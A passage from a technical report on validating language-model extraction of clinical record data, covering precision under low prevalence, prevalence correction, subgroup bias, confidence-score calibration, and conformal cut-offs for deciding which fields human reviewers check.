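The share of flagged patients who don't have the condition depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have a condition, and a system has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system leaves unflagged.

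| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 190 | 98 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 flagged patients, 98 (34%) do not have the condition, even though the system is right about 98.9% of all patients. A 1% error rate produces many false positives because it applies to 9,800 people. In general, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out, the precision is

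precision = Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)),

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and π is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. If developers tested the same system on a set in which half the patients had the condition, they would measure a precision of 99%. A hospital that expected to see 99% in its own records would get 66%.

Klusty and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 12% of the patients without a stroke and 26% of those without a traumatic spinal cord injury, so its specificity was higher for stroke. But its precision was 21% for stroke and 84% for spinal injury, mainly because only 6 of the 100 patients had had a stroke, while 61 had a spinal injury. The researchers had selected patients with billing codes for spinal injury. The system found 3 of the 6 strokes and wrongly flagged 11 other patients. Its accuracy on stroke was 86%, but a program that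 always answered "no" would have scored 94%.

Rare conditions also make recall hard to measure. In the worked example, abstractors could read all 288 flagged records and find the 190 true cases. To find the missed cases, they would have to search the 9,712 unflagged records, which contain only 10. If they read 500 unflagged records at random, they would most likely find no missed cases, but they still could not rule out a miss rate of about 0.6% among the unflagged records. That rate would mean 58 missed patients and a recall of 190 out of 248, or 77%.

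### Correcting a count

Researchers who need a total rather than a list of patients can correct for these errors if they know the sensitivity and specificity. The share of patients flagged, F, is the true cases found plus the false alarms:

F = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

Solving this for π gives the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

π = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

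In the worked example, F is 0.0288, so the corrected prevalence is 0.0188 / 0.94 = 0.02, which matches the true figure of 2%, or 200 patients. The formula cannot identify the 98 false positives or the 10 missed patients, so the list of 288 names is no more accurate. A researcher could publish the prevalence, but a clinic that sent invitations to everyone on the list would still invite 98 people without the condition.

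The corrected figure also depends on how accurately specificity was estimated. If abstractors checked 300 patients without the condition and found three false alarms, estimated specificity would be 99%, with a 95% interval from about 97.1% to 99.8%. The formula gives a prevalence of roughly zero at the lower limit and 2.8% at the upper limit. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find pregnant women in police crash reports, warns that the correction becomes meaningless when prevalence is near one in a thousand. The researchers therefore applied it only to reports that an earlier search had selected, where 78% of cases were real.

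Correcting a model's results against human review can change them substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs. After researchers reviewed some of its answers by hand and adjusted for the errors, the estimate fell to 5.0%.

The error rates have to come from the population that the researchers want to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a study of online moderation, recommends checking a random sample drawn in the same way as the main one, because a set that happened to be available may be easier or harder than the rest. A medical example makes the danger plain. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) compares clinical diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease with autopsy findings.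 Among people who had an autopsy, sensitivity was 67% and specificity 76%. In the whole cohort, 19% had the diagnosis. Putting these figures into the formula gives

(0.19 + 0.76 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.76 − 1) = −12%,

which is impossible. The people who had autopsies were older and sicker, and the error rates measured on them evidently did not hold for everyone else.

Errors also distort comparisons between groups. If sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same in two groups, the observed difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1). With the autopsy figures, the multiplier is 0.43, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 4.3. In that study, ignoring the errors pulled the estimated effect of high blood pressure on Alzheimer's disease substantially towards zero.

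### Differences between groups of patients

When error rates differ between patient groups, they can create a false difference in the extracted data. Suppose 10% of patients in two age groups have a condition and the system never raises a false alarm. If it finds 95% of the cases among younger patients and 85% among older ones, the condition will appear to affect 9.5% of the younger group and 8.5% of the older group. A researcher might then look for a medical explanation for a difference caused by extraction errors.

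Flatiron's study of breast cancer records, *Fairness by design* (Estevez, Mbah and Sheikh, 2025), reports lower recall for patients aged 75 and over than for those aged 50 to 64. Recall was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and precision was higher for Latinx patients. The paper describes the differences as slight. Cohen suggested to Borfitz that some older patients spend the winter in Florida and see other doctors there, which leaves their usual clinic's notes incomplete. Rewriting the model's instructions would not recover the missing information.

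Flatiron has also tested whether such gaps change research findings. *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data* (Mbah, Ho and colleagues, 2025) analysed inequalities in metastatic breast cancer care twice, first using data that a model extracted for 25,055 patients and then using data that human abstractors extracted for 8,530. Black patients died at 1.27 times the rate of White patients in the model's data and 1.34 times in the abstractors' data, with overlapping confidence intervals. Results for income and rural areas were also similar. This is good evidence that the model's errors did not reverse or hide these inequalities, though it doesn't rule out errors in variables that the analysis left out.

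Small patient groups need deliberate sampling. If a validation set contains 50 patients aged 75 or over who have the condition, and the system finds 45 of them, its recall for that group is 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Adding more younger patients would narrow the margin for overall recall but not for the older group.

### New hospitals and familiar notes

Hospitals use different templates, abbreviations and languages, so accuracy at one may not hold at another. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) tested its extraction system on 14 documents from four outside institutions. Accuracy was 89.5% for drug names and 87.0% for doses, compared with more than 90% for both on the original hospital's documents. With so few documents, the true drop could be much larger, or there might be none. Flatiron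 Health's *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM based extraction* describes a more thorough approach, in which pairs of abstractors in the UK and Germany read local records so that validation there doesn't rely on American results.

Testing at a single site can also make a field look easier to extract than it is. Nachbar and colleagues' model scored 100% on the name of the study site, but every patient had attended the same hospital, so the correct answer was always the same.

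Developers can overfit their instructions to the notes they practise on. A physician in Chen's study revised the instructions until GPT-4o answered every question correctly for ten practice patients. On 100 new patients, it scored 95.5%. If Chen had reported only the practice result, readers would have expected no errors instead of about one in every 22 answers.

The test notes may also have been in the model's training data. Researchers have used MIMIC's discharge summaries so widely that passages from them, or answers derived from them, could have ended up there. A model that has memorised part of a note may fill in a field correctly without taking the value from the text, and this would count as a success in a comparison with abstractors. A hospital can guard against this without knowing what was in the training data. It can test the model on its own unpublished notes, preferably ones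 that clinicians wrote after the model's training ended, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. It can also alter a detail in a copy of a note, such as changing an HbA1c of 41 to 47, and check whether the output changes to match.

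## Confidence scores and their calibration

Comparing a system with abstractors shows how often it gets a field wrong, but not which patients' values are wrong. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, attached to each extracted value and meant to help identify the wrong ones. A hospital can use it to decide which values a person should check.

### Where scores come from

The cheapest score uses the probabilities that a model calculates anyway as it writes each token. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, combine them with a geometric mean:

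confidence = exp((1/m) × Σ log pₜ) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where m is the number of tokens in the value and pₜ is the probability of token t. Suppose a model writes "polycystic ovary syndrome" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99. Their product is 0.564, and the cube root of that is 0.83.

The product is the probability of the whole value. Taking the root stops long values from scoring low just because they have more tokens, but it also hides uncertainty about individual tokens. In this example, the model's only real uncertainty was about the first word, and the two easy words after it raised the score from 0.60 to 0.83. Constrained decoding can distort the score further. In the earlier example, it raised the probability of "present" from 7% to 70%, so a score calculated after the constraint was applied would be ten times too high.

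Developers can also ask any model to rate its confidence, but the ratings cluster near the top of the scale. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69.2% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini chose 9 for 84.0%. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy never exceeded 0.124. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models also state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

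*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two kinds of score on 2,487 exam questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a confidence score and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Token probabilities did better for every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10).

A third source of confidence scores is agreement between repeated runs. The software runs the same extraction several times with some randomness and counts how often it gets the same answer. Five runs allow only a few different scores, so many extracted values get the same one.

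Grounding can also supply a confidence score, based on how closely the model's quotation matches the document or, for a scan, how clearly the character-recognition software read the words. This method catches many invented values but not misattributed ones, such as a father's diabetes recorded as the patient's. A correct value can also come with the wrong passage, so *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) calculates separate scores for the value and its location on the page.

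Finally, a small model can learn from checked examples how to combine these signals. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, built one for invoices. GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once filling in the schema and once listing whatever values it noticed. A classifier then weighed 40 measurements, including token probabilities, agreement between the two readings and the sharpness of the image. The table gives each score's AUC on 267 test fields, here the probability that a random correct value scores higher than a random wrong one:

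| Signal | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier using character-recognition signals only | 0.896 |
| Classifier using everything | 0.928 |

The second row ranks values in the same order as the geometric mean. The strongest group of signals came from character recognition, because in many errors the software misread the text and the model then copied the mistake with high confidence. Typed clinical notes have no such signal, so combining signals may improve the score less there.

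Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy among the 80% of fields with the highest scores, which is impossible. That group would contain about 214 of the 267 fields, but only about 196 values were correct overall, so its accuracy could not have been above 92%. The 99.1% may belong to a smaller group of top-scoring fields.

### Errors the model repeats

These scores don't reliably detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model gives too little weight to the word "Father" in one run, it will probably do the same in the next four, and all five runs will agree on the wrong answer.

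Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used trivia and science questions to test how well confidence scores detect errors that a model repeats. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it 15 more times and called the error self-consistent if every answer meant the same as the first. A score based on agreement between answers had an AUC of 0.82–0.92 when the errors varied between runs, but only 0.36–0.54 when they were self-consistent, which is about as good as guessing. That drop is almost guaranteed by the definition of a self-consistent error. It is more worrying that the AUC for token probabilities also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

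Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's leading models. If it does, checking for agreement will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps catch errors when it makes different mistakes from the first. Of the questions to which one model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, a larger model from another developer made the same error on only 9.6%. Leading models share more of their errors than this (see the earlier section on judge models), so a hospital shouldn't count on a rate this low.

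### When providers hide token probabilities

Several providers no longer supply token probabilities for their newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must turn off a model's reasoning to get them, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for token probabilities as "ignored". A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* says that Gemini 3 models no longer return them.

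Access to token probabilities can end abruptly. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests that had worked until that day began to fail. A hospital that relied on these probabilities to choose which fields to review would have lost its method that day.

Without token probabilities, developers cannot calculate their geometric mean or any combined score that depends on it. OpenAI's restriction also covers temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so developers can repeat a run but can't choose how much the runs vary. They can still use stated confidence and grounding. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use all of these signals.

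A second model can also do the scoring. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, send the document and the output to a second model five times with different instructions. In some calls the model scores each field, and in others it lists the fields that look wrong, and the software gives those fields 0.1 and the rest 0.9. Each field's final score is the average. Both researchers work for Cleanlab, which developed the method. The method is a judge model with a numerical output, so it probably shares the weakness of judge models on omissions.

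### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right: nine in ten of the values scored 0.9 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the values into bins by score, ten of equal width in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

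where n_b is the number of values in bin b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the average score in the bin. Suppose 60 values have an average score of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while another 40 average 0.75 and 85% are correct. The system is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, and its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. If a system gets 90% of fields right and scores every value 0.90, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a reviewer can't tell from the scores which values to check. A system that scores every correct value 0.60 and every wrong one 0.50 is badly calibrated, but its scores separate correct values from wrong ones perfectly.

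Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. Developers can use a set of checked values to fit a curve that converts each score to the accuracy observed at that score. When Kumar did this, ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.034, while AUC barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926. The curve leaves the scores in almost the same order, so it can't fix poor ranking.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can get worse as a system improves. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, training raised a model's F1 from 0.819 to 0.986 while its average confidence stayed at 0.84, so ECE rose because the model had become underconfident. Underconfidence is less harmful to a hospital than overconfidence, because it wastes reviewers' time rather than letting errors through.

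### Drug labels and chest X-ray reports

Shrestha and Kim measured calibration on two different kinds of document. The first set was 1,000 drug labels, the standardised prescribing information that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes. GPT-4.1 extracted 128,906 items, such as drug names and side effects, and a judge model, GPT-5-mini, rated 97.7% of them as fully supported. The second set was 100 chest X-ray reports from the MIMIC database, on which they tested GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick. Here an item counted as correct only if its wording and category exactly matched a physician's annotation. Both models had an F1 of about 0.83 or 0.84.

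GPT-4.1 was slightly underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, with an overall ECE of 0.018. Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, with an ECE of 0.147 for GPT-4.1 and 0.085 for Llama.

Shrestha and Kim then used half of the X-ray items to find the lowest cut-off at which no more than 10% of accepted items were wrong. Items below the cut-off would go to a person. They did this once for all items together and once for each category:

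| Category | Rejected, GPT-4.1 | Rejected, Llama-4-Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All items, one cut-off | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| Anatomy | 57.3% | 41.4% |
| Finding present | 52.1% | 0.2% |
| Finding absent | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Finding uncertain | 100% | 100% |

At a limit of 5%, every item from both models was rejected. Uncertain findings, which are phrases such as "cannot exclude" (the radiologist's equivalent of "r/o angina"), failed even at 10%. Only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's and 44.4% of Llama's were correct, and no confidence cut-off separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

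The paper attributes Llama's lower rejection rate to better calibration. But a cut-off depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration alone can't explain the lower rate. Llama also started with fewer errors to remove, about 15% compared with GPT-4.1's 20%.

The 10% limit did not hold either. In the held-out half of the data, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted items and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong. The guarantee that the paper claims for its method applies to an average over many samples, and choosing the loosest cut-off that meets the limit on one sample leaves no margin for error on the next.

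The paper's main finding is the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence, which may come partly from how the answers were marked. A judge model can accept a differently worded answer that an exact match would reject. Lenient marking makes a model look underconfident, while strict marking makes it look overconfident.

Differences within one set of documents are better evidence, because the marking was the same throughout. On the drug labels, GPT-4.1 was overconfident in the section on use in children, where its accuracy was only 74.3% and its ECE was 0.214. With a 5% limit and one cut-off for all sections, the system would have accepted everything, including about 500 wrong items about children. Separate cut-offs for each section rejected all the items about children, 59.8% of those about drug interactions and 41.5% of those about contraindications.

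### Measuring calibration for each document type and field

An average over all documents and fields can hide those where a confidence score is least reliable. A score that works well on one document type may also fail on another. When Harikrishnan and colleagues moved their system from familiar business documents to two new kinds of form, the AUC of its score for values fell from 0.940 to 0.611 and 0.783, and ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.193 and 0.354. Retraining on about 120 checked fields from each new set restored much of the performance of the score for a value's location on the page, raising its AUC from 0.641 to 0.905 on one set and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other.

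Confidence scores can work well when developers check them on the documents in question. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a study of injury claims, values scored above 0.85 matched expert judgement more than 95% of the time. Letters from medical providers typically scored 0.85 to 0.95, and phone transcripts 0.65 to 0.80.

A hospital with ten types of letter and 50 fields has 500 combinations, so checking 120 answers for each would mean checking 60,000. In practice, it would have to pool similar fields and measure calibration separately for those where an error would do most harm or where clinicians often hedge. Few developers seem to do even the pooled measurement. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

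### A cardiac MRI system

Software can check an extracted measurement by comparing it with a normal range and with other measurements, which it can't do with a diagnosis. Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, used such checks in a system that extracts 52 measurements from cardiac MRI reports. They trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on answers from the larger gpt-oss-20b, so that it could run offline. On 220 test reports, it got 99.65% of values right and made no errors in 89.55% of reports. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of human answers for those reports, so the accuracy may partly reflect how well the small model imitates the large one.

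The confidence score for each value is the average of three parts:

- **Plausibility** is exp(−½ × ((v − μ) / 6σ)²), where v is the value and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in a published reference population. The factor of 6 makes it lenient, and a value three standard deviations from the mean still scores 0.88.
- **Stability** compares three runs. Two numbers a and b score exp(−2 × |a − b| / (a + b)), so identical answers score 1.
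- **Consistency** applies the same formula to the extracted value and the value implied by other fields, using 22 known relationships.

Suppose the system extracts an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 55%, which is normal. But the report also gives a stroke volume of 60 ml and a filled volume of 150 ml, which imply 40%, a sign of possible heart failure. The consistency part of the score is exp(−2 × 15/95) = 0.73. If the model repeats its answer and no other formula applies, the other two parts are close to 1, and the average is 0.91. The average stays high despite the error, which a simple rule that rejected any large mismatch would catch.

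Fields with no reference range or formula get a default of 0.7 for the missing part of the score. If a field has neither and the model gives the same wrong answer three times, the score is (0.7 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80, which is above the system's review threshold of 0.7, so the error always passes.

Yu and colleagues checked 100 values that scored below 0.7 and 100 that scored above it. They found errors in 42% of the first group and 1% of the second, so low-scoring values were clearly more likely to be wrong, but they report no ECE. Fewer than 1% of the larger model's values scored below 0.7. If the same error rates apply to that model, reviewing all of its low-scoring values would catch at most 0.42 errors per 100 extracted values and miss about one. The estimate of missed errors is based on a single error in the 100 higher-scoring values checked, and the true rate could be anywhere from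 0.03% to about 5%.

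## Deciding which fields go to a human reviewer

A confidence score ranks extracted values, but someone still has to choose the cut-off below which a value goes to a human reviewer. The usual aim is to accept as many fields as possible while keeping selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields, below a chosen limit. A hospital can estimate selective risk at each possible cut-off from fields that people have already checked. But the loosest cut-off that meets the limit on one sample often does so partly by luck, as Shrestha and Kim's chest X-ray results showed.

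### The add-one rule

A common correction adds one imaginary error to the count. A cut-off passes if

(1 + errors) / (1 + accepted) ≤ limit,

where both counts come from the checked fields that score at or above the cut-off. The software uses the lowest cut-off that passes. If every cut-off fails, it sends all fields to a person.

Suppose the limit is 2%. With a cut-off of 0.90, the system would accept 400 of the checked fields, including 7 with errors. The rule gives 8/401, just under 2%, so this cut-off passes. With a cut-off of 0.85, it would accept 450 fields, including 12 with errors. That gives 13/451, or 2.9%, which fails, so the hospital would use 0.90. The imaginary error matters most in small samples. Even a cut-off with no actual errors needs at least 49 accepted fields to pass a 2% limit.

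If many hospitals each checked a sample and used this rule to choose a cut-off, their selective risks would average no more than 2%, provided that new fields resembled the checked ones, but some hospitals would still be above 2%. This hospital found 7 errors in 400 fields, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.3% on its error rate, so it can't claim with 95% confidence that its own selective risk is below 2%. It could make that claim only if it had found at most 3 errors in the 400, and it would need a further correction if it had tried several cut-offs.

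Statisticians call these techniques conformal methods. They work with any score, even a badly calibrated one, because they rely only on where the errors fall among the checked fields. With a poor score, the guarantee still holds, but more fields go to a human reviewer.

### The receipts study

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested the add-one rule on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Of these fields, 49.0% were correct. Gurram set a 10% limit and, in each of 40 trials, used a random half of the receipts to choose the cut-off and the other half to measure the result. The rule failed for three reasons.

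Errors clustered by document, since a model that misreads a receipt's layout can get many fields wrong at once. This cut the effective sample size roughly in half. In an earlier set of 6,901 fields, selective risk averaged 10.5%, barely over the limit, but it exceeded the limit in half of the trials.

Gurram trained a model to combine several signals into one score. Such a model partly memorises its training fields, so its scores separate correct fields from incorrect ones better on the training data than on new data. When Gurram used the same receipts to train the score and choose the cut-off, the system accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and it exceeded the error limit in 95% of trials. Gurram fixed this by training the score on some of the checked receipts and choosing the cut-off on the others. The system then accepted 26.6% of fields, and 9.2% of those were wrong.

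**Too many fields had the same score.** A software fault had set one of the signals to zero for every field, leaving only 257 different scores, compared with 1,702 in the earlier set. As many as 221 fields shared a single score. A cut-off must accept all the fields with the same score or none of them. The smallest group it could accept contained 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so no cut-off could meet the error limit. No one acted on any alarm about the fault. It was discovered because coverage under a strict guarantee fell by about three-quarters when the amount of data doubled, although more data should have raised it.

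After fixing these problems, Gurram compared guarantees of increasing strictness, all with a 10% limit:

| Guarantee | Coverage | Selective risk | Trials over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk, trained score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Average risk, simpler score | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| 90% confidence, assuming independent fields | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
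| 90% confidence, assuming only independent documents | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

A hospital that relied on the average guarantee with the trained score would have had almost a 50% chance of exceeding its limit. The strictest method never exceeded the limit, but it accepted no fields at all in 19 of the 40 trials. Its guarantee covers the average error rate per receipt, which can differ from the error rate per field. The fall in coverage from 31.8% to 6.0% somewhat overstates the effect of strictness, because all the stricter methods used the simpler score. Among methods using that score, coverage fell from 21.2% to 6.0%.

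Three people then rechecked 149 fields that the system had accepted under the average guarantee and found two errors (1.3%), whereas automatic marking had given a selective risk of 9.7%. Gurram attributes the difference to the automatic marking being too harsh, since 21% of the answers it had marked wrong were right. But correcting for this would lower the selective risk only to about 7.7%, which is still above the 4.8% upper end of the audit's 95% interval, so most of the gap is unexplained.

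Receipts differ from clinical notes, and few hospitals would consider a system that gets half its fields wrong. On a set of scanned forms where 67.6% of fields were correct, coverage was 49.1% with the average guarantee and 28.0% with 90% confidence, so a more accurate clinical system could probably accept far more fields than these figures suggest. The causes of failure are more likely to apply to clinical documents. Errors cluster there too, as in the endometriosis reports, and models that state their own confidence often use only a few different numbers.

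### Limits that no cut-off can meet

Some limits are out of reach whatever the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of fields that a system must send for review when its overall error rate μ is above the limit α:

share reviewed ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If the system accepts a share p of the fields, the accepted fields contribute at most αp errors and the reviewed fields at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives the formula.

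If a system gets 12% of fields wrong and at most 2% of accepted fields may be wrong, reviewers must check at least 10.2% of all fields, even if the system's score ranks every wrong field below every right one. For Gurram's receipts, where 51% of fields were wrong and the limit was 10%, the minimum is 45.6%. No method could have accepted more than 54.4% of those fields within the limit, so accepting 31.8% is a better result than it first appears.

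Most scores are far from perfect. Kotte tested 716 combinations of open-weight model, public dataset, score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%. The best of three conformal methods could guarantee the limit in only 80 of them. Most of the tasks were hard, such as trivia questions, and the models' overall error rates on them were far above the limits. On a simple extraction task with an error rate of 3.3%, the methods met a 10% limit without sending anything for review. Kotte therefore recommends measuring the overall error rate before trying these methods. The guarantees also no longer hold when the documents change, which a later section covers.

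A better score can let software accept many more fields without human review. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, studied invoices and advertising order forms for a bank in Singapore. With a 10% limit, the models' stated confidence and their agreement across repeated runs let the bank's software accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields. A combined score that also used image quality, the value's position on the page and a second model's answer raised this to between 49% and 72%. With a 5% limit, the software accepted between 28% and 68% using the combined score. The gain would probably be smaller on typed clinical notes, which often have no fixed layout.

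### Choosing a limit for each field

A small change in the error limit can take reviewers from checking no items to checking all of them. In Shrestha and Kim's drug-label data, 2.3% of all items were wrong. With a 3% limit, a single cut-off accepted every item, but with a 1% limit it accepted none. On the chest X-ray reports, raising the limit from 15% to 20% cut the share of GPT-4.1's items that went to a person from 41.7% to 6.8%. Figures like these can tempt a team to choose the limit that suits its staffing budget.

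It is better to start from the harm an error could do. *CARE*, a system for checking medical summaries, recommends low error limits where missed content could do serious harm, as in a discharge medication plan, and higher ones where a later reader will still check the source. A research team might accept 5% errors in smoking status, while a hospital might tolerate only 0.1% in drug allergies. With a 0.1% limit, the add-one rule requires at least 999 accepted fields with no errors. Few hospitals will have checked that many allergy entries, so a very strict limit usually means that a person reviews every one. It is simpler to put such fields on an always-review list from the start.

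Fields can also belong on that list because the system often gets them wrong. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at University Medicine Essen in Germany that searches a patient's whole record for each requested value. Physicians checked all 7,326 values it returned for 74 fields in 99 lymphoma patients, and accepted 96.5%. Ten of the fields accounted for 182 of the 253 rejections. The physicians accepted the date of death or last follow-up for only 55 of the 99 patients, and the table of treatments for 59.

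If staff had always reviewed those ten fields and accepted the rest, they would have read 13.5% of the values and cut the error rate among unreviewed values from 3.5% to 1.1%, without using a confidence score. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the ten fields were chosen after the errors were known. It also assumes that the physicians caught every error, although each value had only one reviewer, who could see the system's answer. Still, it would be easy to draw up a list from one batch and try it on the next.

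Separate limits for each field can have uneven effects on different patients. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, held a neural network of an older kind to 97% accuracy on five fields in pathology reports, the level that the US cancer registry programme requires for real use. The table compares its accuracy when it had to answer every time with the share of reports it passed to a person in order to reach 97%:

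| Field | Accuracy when answering every time | Sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 98.0% | 0.3% |
| Site | 91.8% | 17.5% |
| Side of the body | 91.7% | 21.5% |
| Exact location within the site | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Tumour type | 78.6% | 78.5% |

By Kotte's formula, a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have sent only 19% of reports for review of tumour type. The network sent four times as many because its score did not separate them well enough. It sent more reports for review of tumour type than of exact location, even though it was more accurate on tumour type.

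The network also did much better on common tumours than on rare ones. For ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, it accepted 39.8% of reports with the correct type. For breast cancers of mixed ductal and lobular type, it sent 94.1% of reports to a person and gave the other 5.9% a different type. A dataset built only from accepted fields would therefore contain no correctly labelled cases of this cancer, so researchers can't treat those fields as a usable sample while the rest await review.

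### Escalating fields or whole documents

When the model's confidence in one field falls below the cut-off, the system can send only that field or the whole document to a human reviewer. If each document has many fields, sending whole documents saves reviewers very little work. Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, extracted 25 fields from each of 1,113 reports on mouth cancer at a hospital in Kolkata. They used decision models, a new kind of language model that picks an option from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option. With any cut-off from 0.8 upwards, at least 89% of reports had at least one answer that needed review.

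Reviewing individual answers was more efficient. The better of the two decision models, Tev1, got 91.7% of answers right without review. In a simulation, an error-free reviewer checked every answer with a probability below 0.95, which was 40% of the answers, and accuracy rose to 99.3%. In practice, reviewers would save less than 60% of their time, because they have to open a report and read much of it to check a single field.

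*CARE* compared the same two approaches on summaries, allowing at most 15% of documents to contain an undetected false sentence. Rules that rejected whole summaries had to reject 28% to 84% of them to meet this limit, including many with no false sentence. Flagging individual sentences met the limit by marking 8% to 24% of sentences.

There are good reasons to escalate a whole document. A nearly empty note, a letter that matches no patient or a report in an unfamiliar format can produce wrong values in dozens of fields, and a model may be confident about many of them. Errors also cluster, so if several fields in one document fail their checks, the fields that passed are suspect too. A rule could therefore escalate the document after, say, five failures.

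A system can also pass answers to a stronger model before involving a person. Mallick and Roy sent the 38% of Tev1's answers that scored below 0.94 to GLM-5.3-flash, a larger model in the cloud, and accuracy reached 98.2%. GLM-5.3-flash got 98.6% right on its own, so the arrangement saved computation but wasn't more accurate than using the larger model for everything. When the second model was no better overall than Tev1, passing answers to it raised accuracy to 92.7% at most.

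Tev1 never chose "bone not resected", so it recorded bone as "not involved" in all 532 reports where the surgeon had removed no bone. Its answers on bone had an average probability of 0.845 but were right only half the time. Mallick and Roy's figures suggest that a high cut-off catches most errors of this kind, although they conclude that a cut-off cannot catch them. In the simulation, the cut-off of 0.95 left only about 195 of the 27,825 answers wrong, while Tev1 had made about 550 errors on bone alone. A lower cut-off could have let many more errors through. Measuring accuracy on each field beforehand would have exposed the problem with much less work, and the hospital could then have reworded the question or put the field on the always-review list.

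### Omissions

Selective risk covers omissions only if the system counts "not documented" as an answer that can be wrong. Gurram's figures, for example, cover only the values that the model returned. In Essen, the system left 2,886 fields empty, and the physicians found a value for 92 of them, mostly dates. Only 69.8% of empty date fields were correctly empty, compared with 96.8% of empty fields overall. Checking all of the roughly 200 empty date fields would have found about 60 missing dates. Each type of field therefore needs a limit for "not documented" that is separate from its limit for values.

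An omission from an open-ended section leaves no empty field to review. The system in *CARE* therefore scores the sentences of the source instead of the output. A judge model rates each source sentence five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it. The system shows the reviewer sentences that score high enough on importance and low enough on coverage. It limits the average share of a document's true omissions that it fails to show.

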